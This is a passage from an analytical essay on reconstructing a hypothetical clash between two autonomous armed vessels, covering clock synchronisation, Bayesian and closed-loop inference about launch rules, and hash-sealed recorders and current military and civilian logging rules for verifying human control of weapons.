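An official chronology that numbers the events from one to five has to put either the shot or the launch first, which can hide the fact that their order is unknown. Lamport showed how computers can order such events by an arbitrary rule, which works well when they only need to agree on some order. He also showed that different clocks can produce different complete orders from the same events, and that only the partial order is fixed. An investigator who prints a complete list should mark where the order is a guess.

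A recorded trigger can show who fired first. Suppose B's log did include gunfire, with an entry at 12.95 for A's shot that was named as the trigger for the launch at 13.10. A's shot would then have come before B's detection, and B's detection before B's launch, so A fired first whatever the clock offset. The entry would also improve the estimate of the offset. B could not have detected the shot before 11.00 on A's clock, so the offset is at most 1.95 seconds, and B launched between 11.15 and 11.40 on that clock.

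If B's log instead listed the illumination as the trigger, the order of the two shots would still be unknown, but it would matter less for the diagnosis because B would have launched even if A had not fired. Politicians might still care who fired first, but an engineer trying to prevent another clash would look at the illumination.

If the logs don't record what triggered an action, the order of events is weaker evidence of its cause. Lamport's term "happened before" means only that one event could have affected another.

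Concurrent events may be connected in a way that nobody logged. A drone overhead could have detected A's shot and radioed B, linking the shot to the launch through a message that neither log contains. Lamport's relation covers only the messages included in the system, so investigators have to find out what other channels existed.

### Checking the clocks from outside

Digital forensics uses similar reasoning to test whether a computer's clock was right. *Was the clock correct?* (Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which investigators propose a "clock hypothesis" and reject it if it would put an effect before its cause. In the encounter, an offset of 2.50 seconds would put B's detection of the illumination at 9.80, before A switched on its radar. An offset of 1.50 seconds would put B's launch at 11.60, after A had detected it. Only offsets between 1.70 and 2.30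 seconds pass this test, the same range as before.

Vanini and colleagues add the idea of a time anchor, a record that contains both the computer's own time and a time from a reliable outside source. If B had logged a navigation satellite's time signal just before the encounter, the investigator could compare the satellite's time with B's own timestamp for that entry. With an equivalent entry in A's log, the investigator could calculate the offset between the two vessels' clocks without using the radar or the missile.

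The paper tests the method on a Google search and the creation of a file, and treats differences of "a few seconds" as normal. That is precise enough to tell whether a suspect searched for a poison before or after a murder, but the encounter between A and B lasted less than two seconds, so military investigators would need anchors accurate to a few hundredths of a second.

An anchor also confirms that the clock was right only at the moment when the computer recorded it. Vanini and colleagues give the example of a file that appears to have been opened at 10:02, between two anchors. If the clock was five hours slow when somebody opened the file, the real time was 15:02, and the nearby anchors would wrongly suggest that the timestamp was correct. They recommend looking for anomalies, such as an entry showing that someone reset the clock, or a numbered photograph with an earlier timestamp than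 the photograph before it. They leave aside the possibility that someone altered the timestamps later, but investigators working with an adversary's log have to consider it.

In their review *SoK*, Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves (2025) describe research on reconstructing events from digital timelines as fragmented. Studies often cover only one part of the task, such as building a timeline or detecting tampering. An investigator of the encounter would have to do both, because the estimated offset is only as accurate as the four times used to calculate it.

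Investigators of the August 2003 power failure, which left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity, faced these problems. One of their first tasks was to build a timeline in milliseconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Millions of Paths to Blackout*. Experts hoped the order of the failures would suggest why parts of the grid had not disconnected themselves in time. But the records from different areas did not share a common time. NS Energy reported that some clocks had not been set to the national standard and some recording computers were backlogged, so staff had to cross-check the entries.

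A backlog is harder to correct than a clock offset because it can affect one entry and not the next. If B's computer was busy and stamped the launch 0.20 seconds late, B could have launched as early as 10.60 on A's clock. That is outside the range calculated from the two logs, although neither clock was faulty and neither side lied.

### Inferring how B decided to launch

A also wants to know whether a machine or a person decided to launch. The only useful fact in its log is that B launched within 1.40 seconds of being illuminated. Bayes' rule shows how much that fact should change A's beliefs. A starts with a prior probability for each explanation, multiplies it by the probability of so fast a launch if that explanation is true, and divides each product by the sum of the products. The numbers below are invented.

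| Explanation | Prior | Chance of so fast a launch | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 89% |
| Human order | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 10% |
| Fault | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2% |

A first thought a human order was twice as likely as an automatic rule, but now thinks an automatic rule is nine times as likely. The products sum to 0.305, and the percentages sum to 101 because of rounding.

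The answer depends on the priors, which may vary a lot between analysts. An analyst who has seen B's navy advertise automatic defences might give an automatic rule a prior probability of 0.60, while one who believes that B's admirals never delegate the decision to fire might give it 0.01.

| Prior for rule, order and fault | Posterior for rule, order and fault |
|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 96%, 3%, 1% |
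| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 89%, 10%, 2% |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 67%, 30%, 4% |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 49%, 49%, 3% |
| 0.01, 0.89, 0.10 | 15%, 76%, 9% |

If a launch this fast has a probability of 0.90 under an automatic rule and 0.05 under a human order, it is 18 times as likely under the automatic rule. An analyst would still favour a human order only if, before the encounter, they had thought it more than 18 times as likely as an automatic rule. Few analysts would start out that confident, so most would conclude that an automatic rule was more likely.

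However, the 18 is an estimate and could easily be too high. An operator who had been tracking A for several minutes and was ready to fire might launch within 1.40 seconds much more than 5% of the time. If the chance were 30%, the posterior for an automatic rule would fall from 89% to 59%, and the posterior for a human order would rise to 40%. A could improve its estimate by timing its own crews in exercises. If 10 of 200 alert crews launched within 1.40 seconds, that would support the 5% figure, provided B's crews were about as fast.

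The table's estimate for a fault is also doubtful because it assumes that a fault could happen at any time and would rarely coincide with the illumination. A fault in B's warning receiver might make it report every radar as an incoming missile, and B's software would then launch as quickly as in a real attack. If the chance of a fast launch after a fault is 90%, the posterior for a fault rises from 2% to 23%.

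### Two rules that fit the same log

Even if A were certain that B launched automatically, A would not know which rule B had followed. Under a radar rule, B launches 0.80 seconds after it detects a fire-control radar pointing at it. Under a gunfire rule, B launches as soon as it detects a shot. A would detect the launch at about 11.40 under either rule.

B's original log has no entry for gunfire and does not show which rule B followed. The radar rule fits any offset in the range. The gunfire rule requires B to have launched after 11.00, so it fits only offsets below 2.10 seconds, which make up two thirds of the range. B's rule is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the available data could not distinguish between the two rules.

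Which rule B follows determines what A should do next. If B follows the radar rule, A's navy could prevent another launch by keeping its fire-control radar off near B's vessels. If B follows the gunfire rule, turning off the radar would not help, and A's captains would have to hold their fire.

Earlier encounters might help A tell which of the two rules applied. If A had illuminated B for several seconds on twenty previous nights without firing, and B had never launched, A could reject the radar rule, but only if B had not changed its software or put its vessel on a higher alert since then. A's logs of quiet nights may therefore be as useful as its log of the clash, but a navy short of storage would probably delete them first.

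A single encounter also reveals little about a rule's limits. The vessels were 1.5 kilometres apart. If B follows the radar rule only within a certain distance, that limit could be 1.6 kilometres or 16, since B would have launched in either case. To find the limit, A would need records of illuminations at several distances, including some that prompted no launch.

### When each side's fire depends on the other's

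The problem becomes harder when the exchange continues. Suppose both vessels now keep firing their guns, and A counts the rounds in successive ten-second periods. A's program always matches B, so it fires the same number of rounds as B in each period. If a is the number that A fires in a period and b is the number that B fires, then a = b. B's number in the next period is

next b = βa + γb

Here β measures how strongly B reacts to A's fire, and γ measures how B's own fire continues or grows regardless of what A does. Because a and b are always equal, the equation reduces to

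next b = (β + γ)b

A's log therefore gives the sum of β and γ but not either number separately. In the table, both sides' fire grows by a factor of 1.5 each period, so the sum is 1.5.

| Period | Rounds A fires | Rounds B fires | Prediction if B only reacts (β = 1.5, γ = 0) | Prediction if B escalates regardless (β = 0, γ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | | |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
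| 4 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |

Both predictions are perfect, but they describe opponents that would have acted very differently if A had held its fire in period 3. If B only reacts to A's fire, it would have fired nothing in period 4, and the exchange would have ended. If B escalates regardless of what A does, it would still have fired 27 rounds at A's vessel. The investigator needs to know which kind of opponent B was to determine whether the clash would have continued if A had behaved differently.

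Recording more periods would not help, because a and b would be equal in every one. The same problem arose with the clocks, where the logs gave the sum of the two delays but not each delay separately.

The same problem can arise when A does not match B's fire exactly. If A always fired half as many rounds as B, an analyst could recover only the sum 0.5β + γ from the log, not β and γ separately. A delay in A's response does not necessarily help. Suppose A fires in each period the number of rounds that B fired in the previous one, while B's fire still follows the series 8, 12, 18, 27. B could produce that series by only reacting to A, with β = 2.25 and γ = 0, or by escalating regardless of A, with β = 0 and γ = 1.5.

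Control engineers know this difficulty as closed-loop identification. It arises, for example, when they study how a furnace behaves while its thermostat is running. The thermostat sets the heat according to the temperature, so the two move together, which makes it hard to separate the burner's effect from the furnace's own tendency to cool. Economists face a related difficulty, the reflection problem, when they use data in which everyone's behaviour moves together to learn whether people influence one another.

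Engineers usually solve the problem by making the input vary for a reason unrelated to the output, and an accident could vary A's fire in the same way. Suppose A's gun jams in period 3 and fires only 10 rounds while B fires 18. In period 4, B would fire 15 rounds if it only reacted to A and 27 if it escalated regardless. If B actually fires 21, the investigator has two equations, β + γ = 1.5 and 10β + 18γ = 21. Solving them gives β = 0.75 and γ = 0.75, so B reacts to A's fire but also partly escalates regardless of it.

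The jam in A's gun is useful as evidence only if B did not cause it. If one of B's rounds damaged the gun, B might have detected the hit and reduced its fire for that reason. The investigator could then mistake B's response to the hit for a response to A's slower firing.

Engineers can also switch from one controller to another. If A fired half as many rounds as B instead of matching B's fire, the growth factor would become 0.5β + γ. It would drop to 0.75 if B only reacts, drop to 1.125 if β and γ are both 0.75, and stay at 1.5 if B escalates regardless of what A does.

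A captain under fire is unlikely to shoot less so that investigators can collect better data. Before a clash, A could vary its behaviour more safely, for instance by approaching B with its radar off on randomly chosen nights. Illuminating an armed vessel to see how it responds would be much more dangerous, and B might read it as preparation for an attack. B might also notice that A was testing it and change its rule, making the results out of date.

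All of this assumes that A and B responded only to each other. If a third country jammed both vessels' sensors more strongly in each successive period, both might have increased their fire in response. An investigator with no record of the jamming could fit the equation perfectly and still attribute the escalation to the wrong cause.

### Replaying the encounter in a simulation

An investigator might try to settle these questions by rerunning the encounter in a simulator. The table lists what a full replay would need.

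| Requirement | From A | From B | Effect of leaving out B's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision software | The version and settings in use that night | The same | A has to guess B's rule |
| Sensor data | Raw radar and launch-detector data | Raw data from the radar receiver and any microphones | A does not know what B detected |
| Equipment delays | Tests of the launch detector | Tests of the radar receiver | The order of the shots stays uncertain |
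| Human actions | Orders and button presses | The same | A person's choice may look like a rule |
| Surroundings | Other vessels, weather and radio interference | The same, from B's position | An outside cause may go unnoticed |

A can run part of the replay alone by feeding the inputs it recorded that night into its own software. If the software fires at 11.00 in the simulator, A has good evidence that its rule produced the shot. If it does not, investigators should check whether an operator intervened, the hardware failed or they loaded the wrong version of the software.

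That test cannot show what would have happened if A had behaved differently. The recorded inputs include B's launch, which was a response to what A actually did. If investigators switch off A's radar in the simulator but leave the recorded launch in place, the simulated B will still launch at the same moment. To answer that question, they have to replace the recording with a working model of B, which B is unlikely to share.

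A could build its own model of B instead, but a replay that fits the log would not prove the model right, because the radar rule and the gunfire rule would both reproduce the original encounter. If A reran the encounter without firing its gun, the simulated B would launch under the radar rule and hold its fire under the gunfire rule. Either result would only reflect the rule A had put into the simulator.

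A more complicated model would fit the logs more easily, so a good fit would be weaker evidence that the model is correct. The logs contain only five timestamps, and a model of B with adjustable settings for detection delay, launch delay, maximum distance and alert level could probably match them in many different ways. Investigators can guard against this by tuning the model on some encounters and testing it on others. If a model tuned on the clash also predicts that B would launch on nights when it did not, they should reject it.

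The two vessels fired within 0.40 seconds of each other, so small random changes in a sensor's delay could change which one fires first from one simulation run to the next. Investigators should run the simulation many times and report how often each outcome occurs, because a single run that matches the log may show an outcome that occurs only once in a hundred runs.

Investigators of the 2003 power failure ran into these limits even though they had far more cooperation than A could expect from B. According to Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20*, they wrote that the events were so complex that "it may be impossible to ever completely prove" theories about them by simulation. Some companies had not submitted complete data, and some utilities did not fully answer questions about when and why their equipment shut down. David Meyer, an adviser at the US Energy Department,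 said the investigators had not had enough time to examine the events that fully.

A replay is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. If A's engineers tried every plausible delay in B's equipment and the gunfire rule never produced a launch before 11.40, they could discard that rule without seeing B's software. They would still have to decide which delays were plausible for equipment they had never examined.

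## Designing a recorder for an autonomous weapon

A's investigators could not tell which rule B had followed, because B had logged neither gunfire nor its reason for launching. A recorder designed before the encounter could have stored both, and a seal on the recording could have shown whether anyone had altered it. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) outlines such a device for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots.

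*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a post Gubrud (2014) wrote with Altmann, was written for a different purpose, to help police a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but still allow remotely operated ones. Armed forces would not let inspectors read the software that separates the two, and could change it as soon as the inspectors left. The post therefore proposes that a weapon's owner prove after an attack that a person ordered it, rather than prove that the weapon is incapable of attacking on its own.

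### From the operator's console to the inspectors

Suppose a Red officer on shore operates an armed boat by remote control. Under the 2013 scheme, an attack would leave the following trail.

1. The console records the video and data on the officer's screen, a second video that includes her hands on the controls, and the commands she gives. It also records codes identifying her and the responsible commander. Physical keys could hold these codes, and the weapon would not work without the keys.
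2. When she orders the boat to fire, the console saves the stretch of recording that ends with her choice of target and her order. Red keeps this engagement record.
3. A "glass box" at the console stores a hash of the record and the time of the order. Its hardware and software are public, so other states can check what it does.
4. A second glass box, on the boat, detects the shot with its own sensor, through a signal from the weapon, or both. It stores the time and a hash of the boat's own data.
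5. Immediately after the shot, the console sends its hash and time to the boat, where the second glass box stores them.
6. Inspectors from a treaty implementing organization, an international body set up for the purpose, visit periodically. They check that the boxes work and copy the hashes and times.
7. If another state alleges that the boat acted alone, the organization asks Red for the engagement record, computes its hash and compares the result with the one on file.

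The inspectors also check that the order came before the shot. The copy on the boat shows that the boat was in contact with that console.

The timing check depends on two clocks, and Gubrud and Altmann set no limit on the offset between them. Suppose the officer gives the order at 09:30:15.0 and the boat fires 0.6 seconds later. If the boat's clock is one second slow, its box records the shot at 09:30:14.6, and a lawful attack fails the check. If the clock is two seconds fast, the boat's software could fire by itself at 09:30:14.0, a second before the officer presses the button, and the box would record the shot at 09:30:16.0, apparently after the order. To guard against both errors, the boat could send a reply to the console so that the boxes can estimate the offset, as computers on the internet do.

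*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) returns to the scheme to address several practical problems. Red would hand over records only when they no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps months later but probably not much more than a year. Consoles could send their hashes to a national server, and the organization would download them remotely from there. It could examine attacks chosen at random or those that showed signs of cheating, such as a suspiciously fast reaction.

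Random checks are good at catching frequent cheating. If Red faked one in 20 of its 1,000 engagement records, an organization that examined 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. But if Red faked only one record, the chance would be 6%. Blue would need the right to demand the record of a particular clash to diagnose it. A delay of several months would also be too long for a government deciding within hours whether to retaliate.

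For weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, Altmann suggests sending the data to the control station beforehand and having the station compute both hashes. Inspectors could then no longer rely on an independent box on the weapon, because Red's own station would handle all the evidence. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for these weapons still need to be worked out. This gap could affect many weapons, since Ukraine and Russia have both fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn.

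Altmann proposes that, where no treaty exists, a trusted intermediary hold the hashes and later confirm that a recording is authentic. Rivals could adopt this as a confidence-building measure, a step meant to prevent unintended conflict. Red and Blue could even start using an intermediary after a clash. If each deposited a hash of its log before seeing the other's log, neither could then adjust its own to fit the other's, though either could have altered its log before depositing the hash.

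### Sealing many records and opening one

Hashes make good seals because they are quick to compute and practically impossible to reverse. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report on checking compliance with limits on military AI, gives a 64-character hash of the entire Book of Genesis. Changing one letter of the text would completely change the hash, and nobody could realistically find another text with the same hash.

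A short record is easier to guess from its hash. If it contains only the word "automatic" or "manual", Blue can hash both words and see which result matches Red's. Red can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it and keeping the number secret until it discloses the record.

Suppose Red's boat makes eight records on a patrol. One way to protect them all is a hash chain, in which each new link is a hash of the latest record's hash together with the previous link. If Red changes or removes record 3, every later link changes, so an outsider who holds only the last link can detect it. But if Red has never shared a link, it can rebuild the whole chain or cut off its end. Opening one record can also require many extra hashes. To check record 1 against the last link, Blue would need the hashes of all seven later records.

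A hash tree lets Red share fewer hashes. Red hashes the eight records to get h1 to h8, then hashes these in pairs to get h12, h34, h56 and h78. It hashes those in pairs to get h1234 and h5678. Finally, it hashes these two together to get a single code, the root, and gives it to the treaty implementing organization. To disclose record 3, Red sends the record with its random number and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. Blue can then compute h3, h34, h1234 and the root in turn.

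| Blue computes | From |
|---|---|
| h3 | Record 3 and its random number |
| h34 | h3 and h4 |
| h1234 | h12 and h34 |
| The root | h1234 and h5678 |

If the result matches the root on file, record 3 was among the records Red sealed and has not changed since. Blue learns nothing about the contents of the other seven. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so opening one record out of a million takes 20 hashes.

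The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, specifies this kind of tree for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Its standard also includes a way to check that a growing log still contains its earlier entries. Suppose the organization received h1234 after Red's fourth record and the root after its eighth. Red then sends h5678. If h1234 and h5678 together produce the root, Red has not changed the first four records.

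A state can also reveal part of a record without revealing the rest. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, designed a "passport" for each warhead in which every field, such as time, location or type of work, is a separate leaf of a hash tree, so the owner can reveal the location and keep the time secret. They combine an American hash function with a Russian one, so the seal stays secure as long as either function is sound. In their prototype, sealing an entry took 157 milliseconds and produced a code of about 79 bytes, small enough for a patrol boat to send over a poor radio link.

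Trees can also help reveal omissions. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, considered how North Korea might declare its nuclear sites without handing the United States a list of targets. They gave each of 151,200 points on the map a leaf, even where there was nothing to declare. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, North Korea would open that point's leaf to show whether it had declared the site at the start.

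A recorder could divide time the way Philippe and colleagues divide the map. Red's boat would seal one leaf of a hash tree for every minute of its patrol, including minutes when nothing happened. A day has 1,440 minutes, so opening the record for any one minute would take at most 11 hashes. Red could still lie, but it would have to seal the statement "no shot at 02:14" without knowing what Blue's microphones had picked up. The recorder would also preserve records of uneventful nights, which investigators need for comparison.

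Regular seals would fix another weakness in the 2013 scheme. The organization's database would contain the time of every order to fire, so anyone who stole it could see when each console had been busy, although Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish". If consoles sent a hash every minute, whether or not anything had happened, the times would reveal much less.

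### Cheating before the seal

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed a record since it was sealed. If Red's receiver reported a lock-on that never took place, the report would still match its hash, and so would a log from which Red had removed an officer's order before computing the hash. Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that their system also relies on accurate data. They expect states to keep accurate warhead databases because a state that loses track of its own warheads is in danger. A navy also needs accurate logs to repair its boats, but it could keep the true log for its engineers and seal a false one.

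*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that investigators trust a flight recorder because somebody other than the crew built, sealed and opened it, whereas the crew write their own logbook. The glass box resembles the flight recorder, but it hashes data from Red's own console and sensors, which are closer to the logbook. Someone trying to cheat would therefore focus on the data going into the box. Altmann writes that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically. Some of the countermeasures below come from him and Gubrud, and others are inferences from the other designs.

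**Staged inputs.** Red could let software fight the battle while an officer at a console presses a button in front of an old video. The second glass box makes this harder because it has to record a real shot at a matching time. Blue can also compare the light, weather and vessel positions in the video with its own recordings. The organization could issue a new random number every minute for the console to include in its records, to stop Red from preparing a fake in advance. Philippe and colleagues use the same idea to show that a declaration is recent. The organization could also require the hash within seconds, so that Red has no time to make a fake afterwards. If inspectors instead collected hashes every few months, Red would have months to break into the box and replace its contents.

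A military could stage human control without faking a video by letting software choose every target while a bored officer approves each one. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an assistant for guarding a military camp. The user must click on its reports, and it logs the clicks "to ensure that informed decisions were taken", but a click shows only that the user acknowledged the report. The petty officer on the *Vincennes* called out a descent even though his screen showed the correct altitude. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment. A video of the screen would at least show investigators what information the officer had and how long she had to consider it.

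**Unregistered weapons.** Red could send a boat without a glass box. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, so Blue would only have to prove that an unregistered boat belonged to Red, not that it was autonomous. That can be difficult if the wreck has no markings. Cheap drones are another problem because their limited hardware has kept security measures rare, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), which covers small civilian drones and calls tamper-proof logs necessary.

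Inspectors could not examine a million drones, but they could examine a random sample. If 1% of the registered boxes were faulty or altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling from the register would not reveal drones that Red had never registered.

If Red deposited a hash and later claimed to have lost the recording, the hash would prove that the recording had existed. Red could not deny ever having it, as the Soviet Union did for years with KAL 007's recorders, but could still blame a fire or a failed drive. If Red never made a hash, Blue would have to rely on the recorder on the weapon or on Blue's own sensors to show that a shot took place. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* makes a similar distinction for computer logs. Auditors can repeatedly challenge an untrusted computer to prove that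 earlier entries are still there, but this protects only entries made before the computer became dishonest, so it would not help against a state that cheats from the first day.

Red might also give different roots to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026), a logging system for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), guards against this by having several independent witnesses sign each root. Red and Blue could ask three neutral states to sign their roots, so that no single state could help either side cheat.

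If jamming cuts the link just after the officer's order, the boat may fire lawfully without receiving the console's hash. Blue could do the jamming and then accuse Red of using an autonomous weapon. The console's box would still hold the hash and could send it again once the link returned. Having both boxes record when the link was working would also help. If the link had been down for ten minutes before the shot, the officer could not have ordered the attack during that time.

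A stricter design would lock the gun until the hash arrived. This would prevent the boat from firing without a sealed order, but it would also let Blue disarm the boat by jamming the link.

**Captured recorders.** If Blue salvages the boat, it would get only hashes and times from the glass box, but the full recording might also be aboard. Red could encrypt that recording so that only a computer ashore can read it. Blue might also alter the log before publishing it. To prevent this, the boat could seal each entry with a secret key, compute the next key from that key, and erase the old one. Blue would find only the latest key and could not work out the earlier ones from it, so it could forge new entries but not change old ones. Red knows the first key, so it could still alter any entry.

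Red could also switch the recorder off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests building verification chips into some military drones, but warns that a side could stop the verification at any moment. The arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it and each could stop its own verification in response to the other. The incentive to keep verification running would be weakest in a clash, when a side might have something to hide and less reason to care about future cooperation.

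A treaty could still work despite any one of these cheats. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who wanted verification to catch a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, the organization could miss many isolated fakes as long as it discovered a secret fleet of autonomous weapons. But an investigator of the clash in the strait would need one particular record to be true.

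### From proving human control to explaining a clash

Even an honest record of this kind might not explain the clash. The 2013 proposal would exempt some automatic defences against incoming missiles and shells, and one suggested condition is that they protect a place or vehicle with people in it. Neither boat in the strait carried anyone, so the treaty would probably have banned both boats' rules. The organization would find two shots without human orders and conclude that both states had broken the treaty, but it might not learn why either boat fired.

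The scheme also seals records only of attacks. Blue's radar lock-on caused Red's burst, but it was not an attack, so the scheme did not seal a record of it. If Blue's boat had not returned fire, Blue would have had no sealed record.

Researchers who study civilian robot accidents have proposed a recorder closer to what a diagnosis needs. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) recommends that every robot have an "ethical black box" that continuously records its sensor readings, motor actions, internal status and high-level AI decisions. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for one. Unlike a household robot's log, a weapon's log could help an enemy plan an attack if the enemy read it.

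Recent work on sealed records has also concentrated on civilian systems. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring AI agents' logs on a blockchain, a shared ledger outside the operator's control. Military proposals are less specific about logs. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes a workflow that includes "full logs" for audit and investigation, but withholds the underlying mechanisms as trade secrets. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each autonomous military system and sealing its mission plan. Its worked example is a search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. A short search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no design for a sealed log on a weapon.

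The table lists six fields that would help diagnose an interaction failure, with entries for Red's boat. The fields are inferred from gaps in the strait and patrol-vessel examples, not taken from a published proposal for weapons.

| Field | Possible entry | What it would help to establish | What Blue could learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fired because of a radar lock-on | Why the boat fired | How to provoke the boat, or avoid provoking it |
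| Sensor tracks | Positions of Blue's boat and the trawler | Why the boat swerved towards Blue | The range and accuracy of Red's sensors |
| Mode | Automatic fire permitted | Whether a rule or a person chose to fire | When Red leaves its boats unsupervised |
| Software version | A hash of the code and settings | Which version to run in a simulator | Whether Red has changed its software since an earlier clash |
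| Own emissions | Radar and radio signals, with times | What Blue's boat could have reacted to | Signals that Blue had failed to detect |
| Clock error | 0.02 seconds fast at the last satellite check | The order of events in the two logs | Whether Blue's jamming had disrupted Red's satellite timing |

Clock error is probably the easiest field to disclose, because it reveals little about how the boat fights. A hash of the software also reveals little. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors keep such a hash to detect later changes to a weapon's code. Investigators could use it to confirm that Red was rerunning the version that was on the boat that night. The hash would have to cover the settings too, because changing Blue's limit from two kilometres to one could have prevented the clash without changing the program.

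Records of the boat's operating mode and its own emissions are more sensitive, but either could resolve a dispute. The mode would show whether Red's boat had permission to fire automatically. A sailor might still have fired manually, so the log would also have to include his commands. Blue already knows about any Red emissions that its sensors detected. Red would lose more by revealing emissions that Blue had missed, so it could disclose only the entries for the minute in question.

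Blue's own emissions matter just as much. If Blue's sealed log was accurate and showed its fire-control radar switched off at 02:14:07, Red's report of a lock-on at that time would probably be a fault or a lie. If both logs showed the radar on, neither side could easily accuse the other of inventing the signal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping audit trails coherent across organizations to whoever runs the layer that coordinates their agents. That recommendation is meant for cooperating systems, and Red and Blue have no shared operator, so they would have to agree in advance on what to call each event and how precisely to time it.

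The trigger would explain the most about the clash, but revealing it is dangerous. If Blue knew that a lock-on made Red's boat fire a warning burst, Blue could provoke one whenever it wanted a pretext to shoot back. Red could reduce this danger by changing the rule before disclosing the old one, and it might have to change the rule anyway to prevent another clash. If the weapon learned its behaviour and has no written rule, its recorder would have to store the sensor inputs and the exact software version instead.

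Sensor tracks are probably the hardest field to share. Red might be willing to say that the trawler was "within 500 metres" but not to reveal that its radar measured the distance to the nearest metre. Red cannot round the figure after it is sealed, because the hash would no longer match. The boat would have to seal an exact track and a rough one as separate leaves at the time, so that Red could later disclose only the rough one.

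Blue would then have to trust that the two tracks agreed. A zero-knowledge proof shows that hidden data satisfy a rule without revealing the data, so one might show Blue that the rough track was a correctly rounded version of the exact one. Perry and Zhukov use these proofs to check that changes in a warhead's record follow treaty rules. Their proofs took about 33 minutes to generate, which is too slow for a boat under fire but acceptable for an inquiry weeks later. The proof would show only that the tracks agreed, not that Red's radar was right.

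Diagnosis also requires longer recordings than a check on human control does. *Robot Accident Investigation* notes that flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data before overwriting it, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Investigators would need months of data to compare the clash with earlier patrols. If Red's boat stored 10 kilobytes a second, without video, a year's recording would be about 315 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive.

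A sinking boat would be a harder problem. The shooting in the strait lasted only seconds, so a boat that sent one hash a minute could sink before sealing the most important part of its record. It would need to send an extra hash as soon as it detected a lock-on or fired, even though this would show an eavesdropper that something had happened. It would also have to transmit the record itself, because a hash ashore is of no use to investigators if the only copy of the record is on the seabed.

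## What current rules and standards require weapons to record

The main public rules on military AI do not list the events that a weapon must log, so a recorder like the one sketched for Red's boat would be optional. A rule could impose any of four duties: to document how developers built a system, to log what it does in operation, to keep the log after an incident, and to show the log to outsiders. Words such as "traceable" and "auditable" could refer to any of these duties, but in military documents they usually refer to documenting how a system was built.

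### National and alliance rules

The US Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. The directive requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. It also requires displays that show operators the weapon's status, but these help an investigator only if they are recorded.

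Weapons that use AI must also follow the department's ethical principles of 2020, one of which requires AI to be "traceable". Under this principle, relevant personnel should understand the technology, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". If Red had a similar rule, an auditor could learn from the documents who approved the warning-burst rule and how engineers tested the boat's radar receiver, but not what the receiver reported at 02:14:07.

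The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, similarly asks states to develop military AI with methods and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The word "their" limits this to each state's own personnel, so Red's staff can audit Red's boat, but Blue has no right to see anything. The declaration is not legally binding. More than 50 states endorsed it, but Russia and China did not.

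NATO's 2021 strategy on AI has a principle called "explainability and traceability", under which AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The alliance proposes to achieve this through reviews and validation, and the principle does not mention logs. In 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted a principle of "understanding", which requires developers to design systems so that the relevant people can understand them and their outputs. In 2024 the ministry issued a directive, JSP 936, on putting its principles into practice. The directive applies within British defence, so a foreign government could not use it to demand a log.

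Armed forces keep logs even when no public rule requires them, as the tapes from the *Vincennes* show. But without such a rule, an outsider cannot tell whether a missing log reflects concealment or normal practice.

### What a car must record

Civilian standards are more specific about operation. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that an engineering association published in 2021, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from level 0 upwards. It sets separate levels for different groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators, so a robot could be easy for its user to understand and still give an investigator no information. A navy buying an autonomous system could specify a high level for investigators in the contract, but the standard does not require it to.

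Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017, and Winfield and colleagues drafted an open standard for it in 2022. For the clash in the strait, such a recorder would be more useful than a design document because it could connect the lock-on to the burst. However, the standard is a draft for social robots, and no regulator enforces it.

UN Regulation 157 binds manufacturers in the countries that apply it. It requires a data storage system in every car that can keep itself in a motorway lane without the driver's constant attention. The table shows the main events in the original 2020 list. The right-hand column is an inference about what the list might mean for Red's boat.

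| Event that the car must record | Nearest equivalent on Red's boat |
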